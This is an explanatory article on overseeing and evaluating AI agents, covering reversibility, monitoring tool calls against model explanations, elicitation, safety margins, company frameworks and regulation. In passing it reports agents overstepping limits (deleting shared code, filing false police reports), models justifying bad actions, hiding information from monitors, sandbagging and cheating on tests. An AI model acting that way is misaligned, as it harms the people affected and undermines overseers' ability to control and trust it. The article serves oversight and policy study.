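If a user can undo an action, they can correct a mistake by the agent or the reviewer. Claude Code lets Claude edit files inside a project without a check by the classifier, partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests show whether the user could reverse the action, which would help people decide which requests to check most carefully.

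Undo doesn't work on anything that has already reached someone else. Anthropic could not unsend the tip, and a company can't make outsiders forget leaked data. Only 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's February sample appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls. Undo also requires that the user notice the problem while the old version still exists, and that the agent be unable to delete that version. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code.

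### Can people read what an agent is doing?

All these methods except the limits on tools require a person or program to understand what an agent is about to do or has done. In 2023, several writers on AI safety thought scaffolded models would make this easier. A model's internal computation consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, whereas a scaffold passes plans, goals and results between its parts in ordinary language. *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay on the less obvious risks of such systems, calls this "an obvious safety boon". It also accepts Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that people can simply tell such an agent to win a race, instead of designing a numerical reward that it might satisfy in an unintended way.

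The same essay explains why the text may mislead. Information might travel outside the text, a model might compress its notes until people can't follow them, or it might hide something deliberately. Even if none of this happens, a model may not understand a phrase as a person would. Researchers found odd strings of characters that made some GPT-3 models behave unpredictably. Ordinary language is ambiguous too. Dan Neidle reported that AutoGPT, an early agent, tried to report advisers to the UK tax authority after being asked to find ones who advertised tax avoidance schemes.

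In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier that checks for overreach sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations because a model can persuasively justify a bad action, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved it. The tool calls were useful evidence of overreach, but the classifier got worse at catching it when Anthropic also included Claude's messages and the tool results.

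Tool calls deserve more trust than a model's explanations because the scaffold runs exactly what the call contains, so a model can't act through the scaffold without writing the action down. An explanation has no such connection to the action. In the October incidents, investigators can be sure what Claude typed into the police form, but less sure why it did so. The Russian report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) notes Anthropic's similar point that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives.

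A model's explanations are still useful as leads. When Anthropic studied the cybersecurity transcripts, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A list of tool calls alone would probably not have revealed that. Anthropic regards checking actions and monitoring written reasoning as complementary, because either one can look fine when the other is a cause for concern.

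Tool calls are becoming harder to read. When an agent checks expenses with one program instead of dozens of ordinary calls, the reviewer gets a single request, but has to understand the code and predict what it will do with data that neither the reviewer nor the model has seen. Mainly programmers can read such a program, whereas most users could read the ordinary calls it replaces.

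## How can a model be assessed when its tools change after release?

Before releasing a model, an AI company usually tests it for dangerous abilities, using particular tools and scaffolds. After the release, users and other companies can connect the model to new tools or build a better scaffold without retraining it, and the company that tested it may never find out.

Suppose testers find that a model can plan a fraud but can't carry it out, because the test gave it no way to move money. A payment firm then publishes an MCP server, and a user connects the model to it. The finding was correct at the time, but it no longer describes the system the user has.

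Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but Davidson and colleagues point out that far more can afford to improve one.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task. A model that fails may still succeed with a better tool, clearer instructions or more attempts. The best result from the set-ups that testers tried can't be higher than the best result from all possible set-ups, including those that nobody has built yet:

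best of the tested set-ups ≤ best of all possible set-ups

A model's score can vary widely with its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in one scaffold and 95.35% in another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

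METR treats its results as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in the real world. It has found that agents do better on programming tests than in messier settings. Some agents could solve hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A test can both underestimate how well a model would do on the same tasks with better tools and overestimate how well it would do outside the test, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

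### What good elicitation requires

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. OpenAI aims to match what a determined attacker could get from the model. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the model's weights, the testers should also try training it further, because attackers could do the same.

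Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for testing models with scaffolds and extra computing, so that testers assess the systems people are likely to build with them. The company acknowledges that others may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, except in AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google does.

Testers also have to find out why a model failed. METR read through failed runs and found that some tasks had been written as if the agent had tools it lacked. A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lets testers use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability instead of the test result if they can't overcome sandbagging.

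### How large should a safety margin be?

Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer": a company would start protective measures, such as restricting access, before a model reached the level the company considers dangerous. The model could then improve somewhat after release without reaching that level unprotected.

The right size depends on how much improvement the company expects. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points. If later tools and scaffolds are worth a G-fold increase in compute, protections should start at a score of

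60 − 20 × log₁₀(G)

| Expected gain after release (G) | Margin in points | Score at which protections start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 14 | 46 |
| 20 | 26 | 34 |
| 100 (gains of 5 and 20 that multiply fully) | 40 | 20 |

Most of Davidson and colleagues' estimates were above 5, though often for narrow tasks. They doubt whether gains multiply, which suggests that the last row is too cautious. They recommend studying whether total gains have a ceiling, since companies could use a known ceiling to work out the largest margin they could ever need.

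Critics can fairly object that the choice of G is arbitrary. A large margin can also lead to unnecessary restrictions. With G at 20, a company would restrict a model that scores 40, even if nobody ever found a way to raise its score to 60. But a company that uses no margin is also choosing a value for G. It is assuming that the model's score won't rise after release, which is hard to defend given how much tools and scaffolds have improved released models.

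Frequent testing can reduce the margin if gains arrive gradually. At a fivefold gain every two years, a company that retests every six months needs a margin of 3.5 points, compared with 14 if it waits two years. But a single new tool could bring the whole gain in one day, so the smaller margin is safe only if the company notices the tool and retests quickly.

A company can also build a margin into its pass marks. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, so a scaffold that retries and can recognise a correct result could turn a weak ability into a fairly dependable one.

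No number of points can account for a tool that makes a new kind of action possible. OpenAI deals with this by including tools in some of its definitions of danger. For example, a model reaches the highest level of biological risk if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then produce a biological threat without human help. This definition applies whether or not OpenAI supplies the equipment, but testers still need the equipment or a realistic substitute to find out whether the model could use it.

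### METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR used several scaffolds and a projection of future progress to assess whether OpenAI's models could, within about six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own while evading shutdown.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was tested by METR in three scaffolds: METR's usual one, OpenAI's Codex, and a simple one that compacted the context. The model did best in METR's usual scaffold, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, although the tasks were not exactly the same. Testers who had used only Codex would have seriously underestimated the model.

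METR then checked how much its other choices mattered.

| What METR measured or projected | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| With cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| With both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
| Best result on each task from any agent | about 10 h |
| Upper projection for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |

Reporting the best of several results can overstate what a model can do. The 10-hour figure, for example, combines the luckiest attempts of many agents, and METR doubts that anyone could build a real agent that came close to it with one attempt per task. In a safety test, though, overestimating a model's abilities is usually less dangerous than underestimating them.

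For the projection, METR drew many random samples from its past results. For each sample, it estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving and extended that trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It dated the model 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using something similar internally. It used the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below, which is about five times the measured time horizon. The projection therefore works as a safety margin based on past progress. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and judged even a 20-hour horizon too short to pose either danger.

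The conclusion depended on information from OpenAI that METR did not verify, such as its statement that it had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI could also have legally blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight. METR also had little time. It learned that a bug might have affected the model only two days before sending OpenAI a draft, and it collected its main results after learning this.

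METR also assumed in its projection that the trend would not break suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR found that it could work for "at least" 16 hours, according to an English text reposted by the Chinese site 53AI. The forum post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that the model broke the earlier trend. METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models, so Mythos Preview doesn't disprove it, but the result shows that a margin based on past progress can quickly become too small.

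### What do the companies' frameworks require?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety frameworks. The frameworks of the three largest American developers differ in how they handle tools and later changes.

| Company | Scaffolds and tools in tests | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Best scaffolds available | A new leading model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change such as a major new feature |
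| Google DeepMind | Scaffolds suited to the danger under study | A new version of a model whose added abilities could undermine the earlier case for safety |
| Anthropic | No specific rule in the main policy | A report every three to six months, plus extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models |

OpenAI's rule clearly covers a major tool that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT, but it less clearly covers one that an outside developer publishes. OpenAI promises to watch for better scaffolds and elicitation techniques and to reassess its tests "as needed", but OpenAI decides when reassessment is needed.

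Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn before a model could reach a dangerous level between assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may lower these thresholds or test more often. It also monitors models after release. But its formal trigger for an assessment is a new version of the model, so adding a new tool to an old version doesn't automatically lead to a new assessment.

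Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular Risk Reports that cover every publicly deployed model. A fixed schedule helps because Anthropic must review its older models again even if it hasn't changed them. But a dangerous tool could be in use for months before the next report, and the policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to test new tools for the report.

Outsiders can't fully check these judgements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the company's latest changes but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

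New tools are a particular problem when the case for a model's safety depends on what it can't access. OpenAI's framework allows the argument that a model can't cause a certain harm because its permissions are too limited. A user who connects a new tool may unknowingly make that argument false. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, offers a partial remedy by requiring the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. The company could include specific kinds of tools among those conditions, so that their appearance would prompt a new test.

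### What do rules based on training compute miss?

Company frameworks started as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

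AI laws often use training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and the Act's criteria for doing so include the tools a model has access to.

Later modifications are harder to regulate. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model, and connecting a finished model to an MCP server requires no training compute.

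The EU's code of practice, which model makers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, deals with tools more directly. Under the code, they should update their risk report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written in the code's terms, sets points during development and deployment at which a company must run light or full tests. These duties still fall on the model maker, who may not know which tools users have connected.

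Limits on training compute can remain useful even if they don't account for tools. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, studied whether a model can make up for less training by computing more when it answers. On one science test, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the larger-compute group reached with about 111,000. Extra tokens helped less and less. The paper concludes that training compute limits still constrain what models can do, though less tightly than before. It doesn't cover gains from tools.

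### Could governments monitor tools directly?

Stein proposes that governments monitor the tools themselves, and tested the idea on payment tools in a trial with UK financial authorities. A regulator that counts public MCP servers can see a new kind of action spreading before it appears in official statistics, and can then decide which companies to interview or ask for usage data.

Stein suggests that financial regulators measure agents' share of all transactions, whether their activity is concentrated in certain markets or hours, and whether many agents act alike. If agents using the same model all withdrew their users' savings at once, they could cause a bank run. Stein stresses that such risks are still mostly theoretical. Nobody yet knows what level of agent activity should worry a regulator.

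A count of payment servers misses agents that pay through a browser, as well as private tools. In Stein's data, 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can take actions. Stein suggests monitoring published skills as well, since they may show what people use a general-purpose tool for.

The company that runs a model can see more than a regulator can, because tool descriptions are part of the model's context and pass through the company's computers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies analyse what customers send and receive, and restrict access when they find a dangerous use. They think good monitoring could reduce the need for large safety margins. But monitoring would require companies to inspect their customers' data, and it can't cover models whose weights anyone can download and run privately.

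### Who is responsible for the combination?

In the fraud example, the model maker tested the model, the payment firm presumably tested its server, and the user chose to connect them. None of the three tested the model and server together. The model maker can't test every future tool, the payment firm doesn't know which models will call its server, and most users can't run a safety test.

For a few high-stakes actions, the service that carries them out can apply a check that doesn't depend on the model. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate large financial transfers and legal registrations. If a bank enforces such a rule itself, it applies to every model and scaffold, including those released later. This is much harder for a shell or a browser, because an agent's actions there don't all pass through one service.
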